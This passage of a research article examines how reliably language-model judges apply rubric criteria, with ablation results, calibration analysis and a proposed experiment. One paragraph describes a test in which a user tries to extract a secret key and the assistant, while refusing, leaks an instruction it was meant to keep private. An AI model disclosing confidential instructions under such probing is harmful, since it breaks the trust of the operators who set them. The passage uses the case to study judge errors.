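Most of the verdicts that stayed the same when a criterion was reversed were fails. The judge failed Gemma's replies on both the original criterion and its opposite in 82.4% of cases, and passed them on both in only 0.8%. Some of these double fails may be correct. For example, if the original criterion asks for the right dose and the reversed one asks for a wrong dose, a reply that mentions no dose fails both. The researchers checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the intended meaning, but this does not guarantee that every reply meets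 exactly one of the two.

A second experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* largely avoids this problem. It kept the criterion fixed and, for each of 493 conversations, had another model write one reply that met it and one that violated it. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the results expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

| Verdicts on the two replies | Judge | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
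| Passed the good reply, failed the bad one | 37.7% | 25% |
| Failed the good reply, passed the bad one | 17.8% | 25% |
| Same verdict on both | 44.4% | 50% |

The judge did only slightly better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the replies, so some of them may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Even so, a judge this unreliable would be a poor choice for any rubric.

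Newer judges are much better at checking a single criterion. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 pairs, each consisting of one criterion and either an AI research report or a record of an AI coding session, with human labels for whether the work met the criterion. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50.

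| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators were before resolving their disagreements. Qwen3.5-9B is barely larger than Llama 3.1 8B but far better on reports, so size is not the only factor. We therefore can't assume that a current judge ignores criteria as often as Qwen2.5-7B did. These figures may somewhat overstate the judges' accuracy, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and did not reverse any.

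Their example of a mistake also shows how a judge can overlook a failure on the criterion because the assistant behaved well on another point. A user asks a coding assistant to reveal a secret key. The assistant rightly refuses, but its explanation reveals an instruction it was supposed to keep private. The criterion covers only whether the assistant avoided revealing its instructions, yet the judge passes the response because the assistant refused to reveal the key.

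Recent judges also respond to features of a rubric that should make no difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 meant excellent and the highest number meant poor, and left the descriptions unchanged. They converted the new scores back to the usual direction and compared them with the originals. Because a judge's scores can vary even when nothing changes, they also measured how often it gave the same score again on the original scale.

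On MT-Bench replies, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 74.4% of the time when it repeated the grading and 58.9% when the score numbers were reversed. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 95.6% and 62.3%. GPT-5.4 was more consistent on BiGGen-Bench, which describes each score specifically for each instance, at 89.2% and 85.0%. MT-Bench has twice as many score levels, so part of that difference comes from the scale. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the numbers lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations and did not change it in the other.

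This weakness also affects direct judges, since in MT-Bench they give one overall score. Yes-or-no criteria avoid it because they have no numbered scale.

Earlier work had raised doubts about how much judges use detailed instructions. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared three prompts on eight datasets that include human ratings of 34 qualities. The first prompt asked the judge only how good the response was. The second named one quality, such as coherence, and the third also defined it and described every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 with the first prompt, 0.468 with the second and 0.469 with the third. On Topical-Chat, the dialogue dataset, the average correlation across judges was 0.421, 0.426 and 0.426 for the same three prompts.

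The definitions therefore added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo once it knew which quality to rate. It may have ignored them, or they may have matched what it already understood by words like "coherence". The experiment doesn't show which, because the definitions were mostly conventional. Results for weaker models varied. With the full description, Llama 3 8B improved from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

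With those prompts, the judge gave one graded score per quality, so the result doesn't apply to specific checks. For example, the nut-allergy question in MultiChallenge pointed the judge to a detail it might have missed.

### Criteria that point the wrong way

Following a bad criterion closely is harmful, and some of GPT-4o's own criteria were bad in the tests by Shen and colleagues. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) separated good rubrics from bad ones to see how much of such harm comes from rubric quality.

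They trained two small judges, based on Tulu 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, to choose between two answers. The test pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is the more polished one. For each pair, the untrained version of the model wrote five rubrics, each with a list of yes-or-no questions, and GPT-5 graded the rubrics from 1 to 5. The table shows the judges' accuracy, in percent, on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad rubric (1 or 2).

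| Rubric | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

Each judge did about 11 percentage points worse with a bad rubric than with no rubric. The judges must have been using the criteria, because a bad rubric could not have misled a judge that ignored it. Random rubrics made little difference on average, but some could easily have helped while others did harm.

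The gap between good and bad rubrics is partly due to how GPT-5 graded them. GPT-5 knew which answer was meant to score higher and considered how well each rubric separated it from the worse one, so a rubric that favored the wrong answer was likely to get a low grade. A developer who doesn't already know the right answer would find it harder to pick out the bad rubrics.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judge to classify each rubric as helpful or misleading, and to judge without the misleading ones. They also trained the model that writes the rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the Qwen3-8B judge averaged 74.7% accuracy without rubrics, 75.6% with rubrics from the untrained model, and 78.5% with the full method. The Tulu 3 8B judge averaged 55.0%, 52.8% and 58.3%. Because both models were trained, it is hard to say how much the fallback contributed, but the results suggest that a direct verdict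 can be a useful backup when the judge classifies the rubric as misleading.

A set of sensible criteria can also fail to settle which of two replies is better. Suppose a second assistant curtly recommends a noisy vegetarian restaurant. The steakhouse reply meets four of the five criteria in the restaurant rubric, and this one meets three. Without weights, the rubric doesn't settle whether diet matters more than noise and tone together. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges in such cases often choose a winner anyway, without stating the assumption behind their choice. It counted 577 choices that the rubric did not support and that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. In all 577, the judge had picked the answer that met more criteria, although the test had banned choosing on that basis. A total score with stated weights avoids the hidden assumption.

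The last kind of mismatch is between the text of a criterion and what human raters meant by it. This may help explain why the three language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* scored most of the dialogue datasets lower than people did. On FED-Dialogue, which rates whole chatbot conversations, their scores on graded criteria averaged 0.35 to 0.55 levels lower, mostly on three-level scales. The paper traced some of these gaps to the human raters' habits, which the criteria didn't mention.

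The clearest comparison uses the same criterion, in the same words, for two sets of dialogues, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. Its three levels are dull, somewhat interesting and interesting. Human raters gave the top level to 34.7% of replies in Topical-Chat and 59.4% in PersonaChat. The table shows the percentage of replies for which each judge matched the human rating, before and after the researchers raised all of that judge's scores by one level.

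| Judge | Topical-Chat, original | Topical-Chat, raised | PersonaChat, original | PersonaChat, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.7 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.4 | 40.8 | 23.3 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5 | 37.5 | 23.3 | 71.7 |

Raising the judges' scores made agreement much better on PersonaChat but much worse on Topical-Chat, so the judges aren't simply too harsh. The PersonaChat raters may have judged each reply against the other replies in that collection, which are mostly short small talk. The judges were given only the criterion and one dialogue, so they could not make that comparison. Part of the PersonaChat improvement is less meaningful, however, because most of the human ratings were at the top level, and raising every score moves many more of the judges' scores to that level.

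In other cases the raters seem to have departed from the written criterion. One Topical-Chat criterion requires the reply to make good use of a given fact. Three of the sampled conversations had no fact, but the raters passed all 18 replies to them. Each of the three language-model judges failed 12 or 13 of the 18, which is arguably the more literal reading. Another criterion requires only that a reply be understandable and explicitly allows it to be poorly formed. The raters failed some replies that contradicted themselves, such as one where the speaker doesn't watch a show but doesn't "really" watch it either. The judges passed that reply because its meaning was clear enough.

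*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* calls this explanation exploratory because the researchers found the habits by looking at the judges' errors. They did not test whether rewriting the criteria or giving the judges examples would close the gap. Perplexity's Decider, a specialized model in the same study, received the same criteria but passed 16 of the 18 replies without a fact, as the raters did, so missing conventions can't be the whole explanation. A shared reluctance to give top scores may also contribute.

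When a developer compares two versions of a chatbot, a constant difference between the judge's scores and human ratings mostly cancels out. The difference matters more when the developer sets a fixed pass mark, or when the judge's scores are already at the bottom of the scale. On depth in FED-Dialogue, each of the three language models matched the human rating in 4% of conversations, compared with 58.4% for a typical human rater. If a judge already gives a good conversation the lowest rating for depth, its score can't fall when the next version gets worse.

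## Ablation studies: which scoring components matter

A comparison between a direct judge and a rubric usually changes several things at once, so it can't show which of them made the difference. An ablation study removes or replaces one part of a scoring method, keeps the rest the same and measures how much performance changes. The parts of a typical rubric method that researchers can test this way are:

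| Component | Ablation |
|---|---|
| A criterion | Delete it and score the same conversations with the others |
| The weights | Give every criterion the same weight |
| The level descriptions | Keep the scale but delete the text that explains each score |
| The reasoning step | Ask for the verdict alone |
| Separate calls | Put all the criteria in one prompt |
| Calibration to human ratings | Use the judge's raw scores |
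| The judge model | Give the same prompts to another model |

Some scoring components that look important have little effect. In the experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues, for example, level descriptions raised GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings by only 0.001.

### Removing one criterion at a time

The usual way to test criteria is to leave each one out in turn. If $C$ is the full set of criteria and $M$ is any measure of how well the rubric works, the contribution of criterion $j$ is

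$$\Delta_j = M(C) - M(C \setminus \{j\})$$

A large positive $\Delta_j$ means the rubric gets worse without the criterion. A value near zero is harder to interpret, because another criterion may measure the same thing.

Suppose a developer has 100 damaged restaurant conversations. In 50 of them the assistant ignores the user's diet, and in the other 50 it ignores her budget. The rubric has three criteria, and the judge applies them perfectly:

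- A: the restaurant suits the user's diet
- B: the user could eat a full meal there
- C: the restaurant fits the user's budget

| Criteria in the rubric | Detection rate | Loss compared with the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | – |
| B and C | 100% | 0 |
| A and C | 100% | 0 |
| A and B | 50% | 50 points |
| C only | 50% | 50 points |

A and B each look useless because the steakhouse fails both, so either criterion still catches it when the other is removed. A developer who deleted every criterion with a $\Delta_j$ of zero would remove both and miss half of the damaged conversations. The safe procedure is to delete one criterion and then retest the rest.

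Another option is the Shapley value, which is the average gain from adding a criterion, taken over every possible order of adding the criteria. Here it gives 25 points each to A and B, and 50 to C. Ten criteria make 1,024 possible rubrics, but if the judge gave each verdict in a separate call, the results for all of them can be calculated from the existing verdicts. In whole-rubric judging, deleting a criterion can change the verdicts on the others through rubric interference, so the judge has to grade everything again for each rubric.

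### From one question to nine

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project first published in 2024, has the most detailed ablation on conversations. It predicts users' overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, with conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers nine questions in separate calls. One is about overall satisfaction, and the other eight cover naturalness, sources, citations, redundancy, conciseness and efficiency.

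For every question, the method records the probability of each possible answer. A small neural network uses all these probabilities to predict the rating a particular human rater would give. The researchers trained it on 741 ratings of 250 conversations with simulated users, then tested it on 223 conversations in which the human raters were the users.

The table shows what each step added. Error is the root-mean-square difference from the human rating, so lower is better, and correlation is Pearson's.

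| Method | Error, simulated users | Correlation, simulated users | Error, real users | Correlation, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer to the overall question | 0.984 | 0.153 | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Probability-weighted answer | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Overall question, calibrated to each rater | 0.801 | 0.198 | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Eight criteria added | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.350 |

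Guessing the average rating every time would give an error of 0.82 on both sets. The direct judge did worse than this before calibration and only slightly better after it. With real users, correlation rose from 0.143 to 0.350. Calibration accounts for about a third of that rise, and the eight criteria account for the rest. Calibration also accounts for about a quarter of the reduction in error.

The error figures need caution because they don't fit the correlations. If human ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, predictions that correlate with them at $r$ can't have an error below

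$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Always guessing the average rating gives an error about equal to the standard deviation, $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.82 for the simulated conversations. A correlation of 0.401 would then imply an error of at least 0.75, but the reported error is 0.396. The correlation and the error were probably calculated differently, such as one over all ratings together and the other averaged over raters. Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the errors that their method explains about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction, but a correlation of 0.350 would suggest about 12%.

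They then removed one component at a time and tested the result on real users:

| Removed | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Overall satisfaction question | 0.554 | 0.287 |
| Naturalness | 0.463 | 0.313 |
| Grounding in sources | 0.471 | 0.279 |
| Presence of citations | 0.573 | 0.075 |
| Suitability of citations | 0.497 | 0.311 |
| Choice of the best citations | 0.506 | 0.192 |
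| Redundancy | 0.424 | 0.348 |
| Conciseness | 0.532 | 0.254 |
| Efficiency | 0.510 | 0.161 |
| Adjustment to individual raters | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Training on all nine questions | 0.525 | 0.226 |
| Final training on satisfaction alone | 0.493 | 0.249 |

Redundancy is the only component whose removal made no significant difference. It may be unimportant, or conciseness and efficiency may cover the same faults, as criteria A and B do in the restaurant example. Removing all three together would help settle this.

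Removing the citation question lowered the network's correlation to 0.075, well below the 0.211 from the calibrated overall question alone. The network still had that question and seven criteria as inputs, so missing information can't explain why it did worse than the question alone. It may have learned patterns from the simulated conversations that didn't hold for real users, which is a risk with only 741 training ratings.

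A criterion can also help without measuring what it is named for. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about efficiency had a correlation of only 0.059 with human answers to the same question, yet removing them cut the correlation for satisfaction by more than half. The network was presumably using them as evidence of something other than efficiency.

In another test, the network also received the human raters' answers to the eight specific questions. Its correlation with satisfaction rose to 0.717, so answers to these questions can be much more informative than the judge's were. A stronger judge than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, might close part of this gap.

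Every version with the added criteria also uses the trained network, so these results don't show how well the nine answers would work as an ordinary rubric with fixed weights. The gain in the last step of the first table therefore comes from the criteria and the learned way of combining them.

### How much of the gain is calibration?

Calibration helped much more in *MELISSA*, presented at a 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions. It tested judges on 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI and annotated by experts. The method divides each conversation into parts and learns from human judgments how to correct the model's biases. This correction alone reduced the error by more than half, and a corrected GPT-4o-mini beat an uncorrected Claude 3.5. An optional audit step had mixed results because it often changed scores that were already well calibrated.

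*MELISSA* concludes that language models have more trouble using the scale than telling good conversations from bad ones. A fall in error isn't enough to establish this, because squared error has two parts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s^2$$

Here $b$ is the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts', and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Suppose the experts' scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge gives every interview a 9. Its error is 3.16. Subtracting 3 from every score lowers the error to 1, a reduction of 68%, but the judge still gives the best and worst interviews the same score.

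Like any rescaling, such a correction can't separate two conversations that previously had the same score. Calibrating a single overall score therefore does little to help a developer detect damage, even if it brings the judge much closer to human raters.

To separate calibration from the rest of a rubric method, researchers can apply the same calibration to both sides. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, did this with essays, summaries and short texts describing structured data. Their direct judge read the human-written rubric and gave one score, so both sides started with the same criteria. Their own method, RULERS, has four additional parts:

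- a model turns the rubric into a fixed list of 20 items, which stays the same for every text
- the judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present
- the judge supports its verdicts with evidence from the text, such as short quotations that a program can check
- a formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples turns the results into a final score

The table shows agreement with human scores, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The plain checklist is CheckEval, an earlier method that turns criteria into simple questions.

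| Material | Direct | Direct, calibrated | Plain checklist, calibrated | RULERS | Share of RULERS's gain from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 33% |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 54% |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 | 36% |
| Descriptions of data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 | 56% |

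The last column shows the improvement from calibrating the direct judge as a fraction of the gap between the uncalibrated direct judge and RULERS. By this measure, calibration accounts for about a third of the gap on essays and slightly more than half on the other two kinds of text.

The plain checklist's results make the case for rubrics look weaker. With the same calibration, the checklist scored almost the same as the direct judge on all four sets, and none of the differences is clearly larger than the random error. Before calibration, the checklist had seemed much worse on the learners' essays (0.105 compared with 0.240), but most of that gap came from how the two methods used the scale.

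RULERS did much better than the plain checklist on essays, but some of its advantage may come from learned weights or extra computation. For RULERS, the calibration formula received several trait scores and other signals and could learn how much weight to give each, while for the direct judge and the plain checklist it received only one final score. RULERS also used between 2.2 and 3.8 times as many tokens as the direct judge.

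Hong and colleagues also removed parts of RULERS one at a time. Agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.07 without the fixed checklist, by 0.02 to 0.05 without the evidence, and by 0.04 to 0.11 without the step that matches the spread of scores to that of human scores. Most of these losses are within the margin of error, and only the largest, 0.11 on the descriptions of data, is clearly outside it.

On argumentative essays, every reduced version still beat the calibrated direct judge by at least 0.11. The parts may overlap, as in the restaurant example, or most of the benefit may come from something all the versions kept, such as the fitted formula. Because no version removed the formula, the ablation doesn't show how well the checklist would work without it.

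### Checklist items that help and harm

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested both whole checklists and individual items, using single answers rather than conversations. The answers came from LLMBar, which has pairs of answers with a human preference between them, and InFoBench, which has 250 answers that people scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, and eight models served as judges.

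The judge answered yes, no or "not applicable" to each item and then gave its own final verdict. No formula combined the answers, so the method falls between rubric scoring and direct judging.

Checklists helped more when judges compared two answers than when they scored a single answer. In comparisons, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, though GPT-4o did worse with one kind of checklist than with none. Results for single answers were mixed, and four of the eight judges agreed least with people when using the basic checklist.

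The researchers also tried using a checklist only when the judge seemed unsure. Each judge graded every case ten times without a checklist, and the researchers added one only if those verdicts disagreed enough. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type on pairs of answers, and in none of 48 on single answers.

To find out which items mattered, Furuhashi and colleagues used their smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first measured whether a whole checklist brought the judge closer to the human score:

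$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = |h - s_{\text{none}}| - |h - s_{\text{all}}|$$

where $h$ is the human score, and $s_{\text{none}}$ and $s_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's average scores without and with the checklist. They kept the checklists that made a large difference in either direction and removed their items one at a time:

$$\Delta_{\text{item}} = |h - s_{\text{all}}| - |h - s_{\text{removed}}|$$

They classed an item as negative if removing it moved the score closer to the human score, and as positive if removing it moved the score further away.

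| | Pairs of answers | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive items in helpful checklists | 1,079 of 2,018 (53.5%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |
| Negative items in harmful checklists | 3,847 of 9,157 (42.0%) | 599 of 1,472 (40.7%) |

These percentages probably exaggerate how many items really help or harm, because any change above or below zero counted and most changes were small. The selection of checklists could also create part of the pattern. A checklist may have seemed very helpful partly because its ten gradings happened to land close to the human score. Grading again without any one item would then tend to give a score further from the human one, which would make every item look positive. This may help explain why all 56 items in the helpful checklists for single answers looked positive.

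The rubric items that distorted scores the most usually looked reasonable. The researchers read 204 items whose removal had brought the score much closer to the human score. They judged 177 (87%) to be usable criteria and 21 (10%) to cover too little of what made an answer good. About three-quarters of the usable items also matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks.

A reasonable checklist item can still move a judge's score away from the human score. In one example, the task was to name the programming language of a short piece of code. The checklist asked whether the answer recognized the `printf` function as characteristic of C, and whether it recognized the syntax of the condition. The judge matched the human score of 5 without the checklist but not with it. An answer that said only "C" would be correct but could fail both items.

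The same item could also be positive in one checklist and negative in another. For a task about rewriting an email, several checklists included an item on whether the new version kept a professional tone throughout. This item was positive in two, negative in a third and neither in a fourth. The difference may be noise, or an item's effect may depend on the other items in the checklist. Either way, a developer can't build a good rubric just by collecting items that helped elsewhere.

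### Putting a known fault into a rubric

Removing items from a flawed checklist leaves the cause of the flaw uncertain. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead added known faults to good rubrics. They produced 720 faulty versions of 60 expert-written rubrics for workplace and command-line tasks. Their list of faults is called RIFT (Rubric-Failure Taxonomy). The examples in this table apply each fault to the restaurant rubric.

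| Fault | How it changes a criterion or rubric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Replaces a clear condition with a vague one | "Recommends an appropriate restaurant" |
| Ungrounded verification | Asks for a check but gives no means of making it | "All details about the restaurant are correct" |
| Non-atomic | Merges two criteria into one | "Suits the diet and fits the budget" |
| Missing criteria | Deletes a criterion | Nothing about diet |
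| Rigid | Adds a requirement that the user didn't make | "Names the restaurant in the first sentence" |
| Redundant | Adds a criterion with the same meaning | "Suits the diet" and "Is suitable for her diet" |
| Misaligned | Checks something that the user didn't want | "Explains the benefits of a vegetarian diet" |
| Hackable | Replaces the real condition with a superficial one | "Uses the word 'vegetarian'" |
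| Miscalibrated weighting | Moves weight to less important criteria | 1 point for diet and 5 for tone |

The researchers measured the effects on the rubrics themselves and did not use the rubrics to score any work. One of their 17 measures is the content validity ratio, which the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for employment tests. Five simulated experts vote on whether a criterion is essential, and

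$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $n$ of the $N$ experts vote yes. Four votes out of five give a ratio of 0.6, and the possible values run from −1 to 1.

Making half of the criteria hackable lowered the average ratio by 0.80 for the workplace rubrics and 0.61 for the command-line ones. Rigid and misaligned criteria also lowered it considerably. Deleting, duplicating or merging criteria mainly changed the measures that count criteria.

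Merging criteria misleadingly raised their average relevance, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. Anyone who chose rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to choose ones with fewer, broader criteria.

Merging criteria can make a rubric more sensitive to a reply's first flaw but less sensitive to any others. Suppose the restaurant rubric combined diet, budget and noise into one criterion worth 10 of the 12 points. If the judge applied that criterion correctly, the steakhouse would fail it and score 2/12, or 0.17, compared with 0.58 under the original rubric. But the score would not fall further if the steakhouse was also noisy and too expensive, and the developer couldn't tell from the verdict which condition the reply had failed.

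Moving weights between criteria barely changed the 17 measures, since only one of them uses the weights. Aich and colleagues therefore added other measures, including the highest share of the total score that a response could keep after failing one essential criterion. With positive weights, this is one minus the smallest share of the total weight held by any essential criterion. It averaged 95% in the experts' original rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the weights tended to favor criteria that simulated experts considered less essential. GPT-5.5 simulated these experts by playing different roles, so the real experts who wrote the rubrics may have had good reasons to disagree.

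A simple classifier using the 17 measures identified the right fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics. The classifier had a large advantage because it received the change from each rubric's original version, while Claude received only one version. A developer who inherits a faulty rubric usually has no clean original to compare it with.

In the missing experiment, a judge would score the same original and damaged conversations with each clean and faulty rubric, and researchers would compare the detection and false-alarm rates. This would show how much each fault matters to a developer and which faults do no harm when the judge is strong.

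### Different targets favor different components

A component that brings scores closer to human ratings may not help predict whether a conversation succeeds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, using conversations from a Chinese matchmaking platform where sales agents talk to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human agents on seven qualities, each from 1 to 5. Of these, 25 had led to a verified payment.

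| Quality | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the user needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.018 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant after a correction for testing seven qualities. The total score correlated with sales less strongly than either of its two best parts, at 0.272 or 0.291 depending on how the researchers handled missing scores. This difference may be due to chance, because 60 conversations are too few to measure it precisely.

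Changing the weights works as an ablation, although the weights of some other qualities also had to change each time:

| Weighting | Weight of pacing | Weight of memory | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14% | 14% | 0.230 |
| Original weights | 20% | 10% | 0.291 |
| Memory removed | 20% | 0% | 0.302 |
| Pacing raised | 40% | 10% | 0.329 |
| Both changes | 40% | 0% | 0.351 |

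Removing the memory score helped very little, and most of the gain came from giving more weight to pacing. Even the best total did slightly worse than one score alone, the one for finding out what the user needs. The researchers also chose weights using three-quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in three of four trials, but each trial tested only 15 conversations and the results varied widely.

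The study's small pilot had the opposite result. Across its 14 conversations, those without a sale scored higher on average. But human agents made all three sales, while the AI agents scored well on memory. Good conversation appeared to hurt sales mostly because the human and AI agents differed. An ablation can mislead in the same way whenever it mixes conversations from different sources.

Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that memory doesn't matter for these sales and that a better judge would find the same thing. But they did not compare Claude's memory scores with human ones, so the scores may be too inaccurate to predict anything. Memory could also matter but have no measurable effect here if the agents rarely forgot anything important.

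Memory has almost no value for predicting sales in this sample, but it may be essential for detecting when an assistant forgets a user's diet. A developer who dropped memory from every rubric because of this result would remove the quality that the steakhouse recommendation damages most. Pacing is among the best predictors of a sale, but its score wouldn't change if the assistant recommended the wrong restaurant at the right moment.

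In *LLM-RUBRIC*, calibrating the predictions to individual raters was one of the most valuable steps for matching their ratings. Calibration would matter much less for detecting damage, because a rater's habits affect the scores of the original and damaged versions in much the same way.

Sales are also an imperfect measure of a good conversation. In a selected group of successful sales conversations on the platform, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase and 43% mentioned a refund. Weights that predict payments well might give a high score to a conversation that the user later regrets.

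### A minimal crossed design

To find out whether separate criteria improve the detection of damage, an experiment needs to vary two things, the judging method and the type of edit. Everything else should stay the same. For the restaurant conversations, the edits could be:

| Version | Change | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | – |
| Damage that a criterion covers | The assistant recommends a steakhouse | Fall |
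| Damage that no criterion covers | The assistant falsely says that it has booked a table | Fall |
| Rewording | The same recommendation in other words | Stay the same |
| Padding | The recommendation appears twice | Stay the same or fall slightly |

The two methods use the same model and five criteria. The direct judge receives the criteria as a paragraph and gives one overall score. The rubric judge grades one criterion per call, and a fixed formula combines the five verdicts. To keep the number of calls equal, the direct judge grades each version five times and a program averages the scores. The model has to run with some randomness, or the five gradings would be nearly identical. Both methods should also have the same reasoning limit per call.

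With $R$ as the detection rate for one type of damage and $F$ as the false-alarm rate on rewordings, the advantage of separate criteria is

$$E = (R_{\text{rubric}} - F_{\text{rubric}}) - (R_{\text{direct}} - F_{\text{direct}})$$

A method that lowers its scores after every edit gets no benefit on this measure. The developer should calculate $E$ separately for the two types of damage, because a rubric could have a clear advantage on faults that its criteria cover and a disadvantage on the rest. Padding needs a separate check for verbosity bias.

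The experiment would be fairly large but affordable. If the methods disagree on 30% of the damaged pairs and 30% of the reworded ones, the developer would need about 460 original conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting an $E$ of 10 percentage points. Running both methods five times on each of five versions of every conversation would take 23,000 calls.

A third method, a direct judge with no criteria, would add another 11,500 calls. The difference between the two direct judges would measure how much the judge improves when given the criteria, while $E$ measures how much it improves when it judges them separately. The developer could then test each criterion without more calls by recalculating the rubric scores from the saved verdicts with any criterion, or any pair of criteria, left out.
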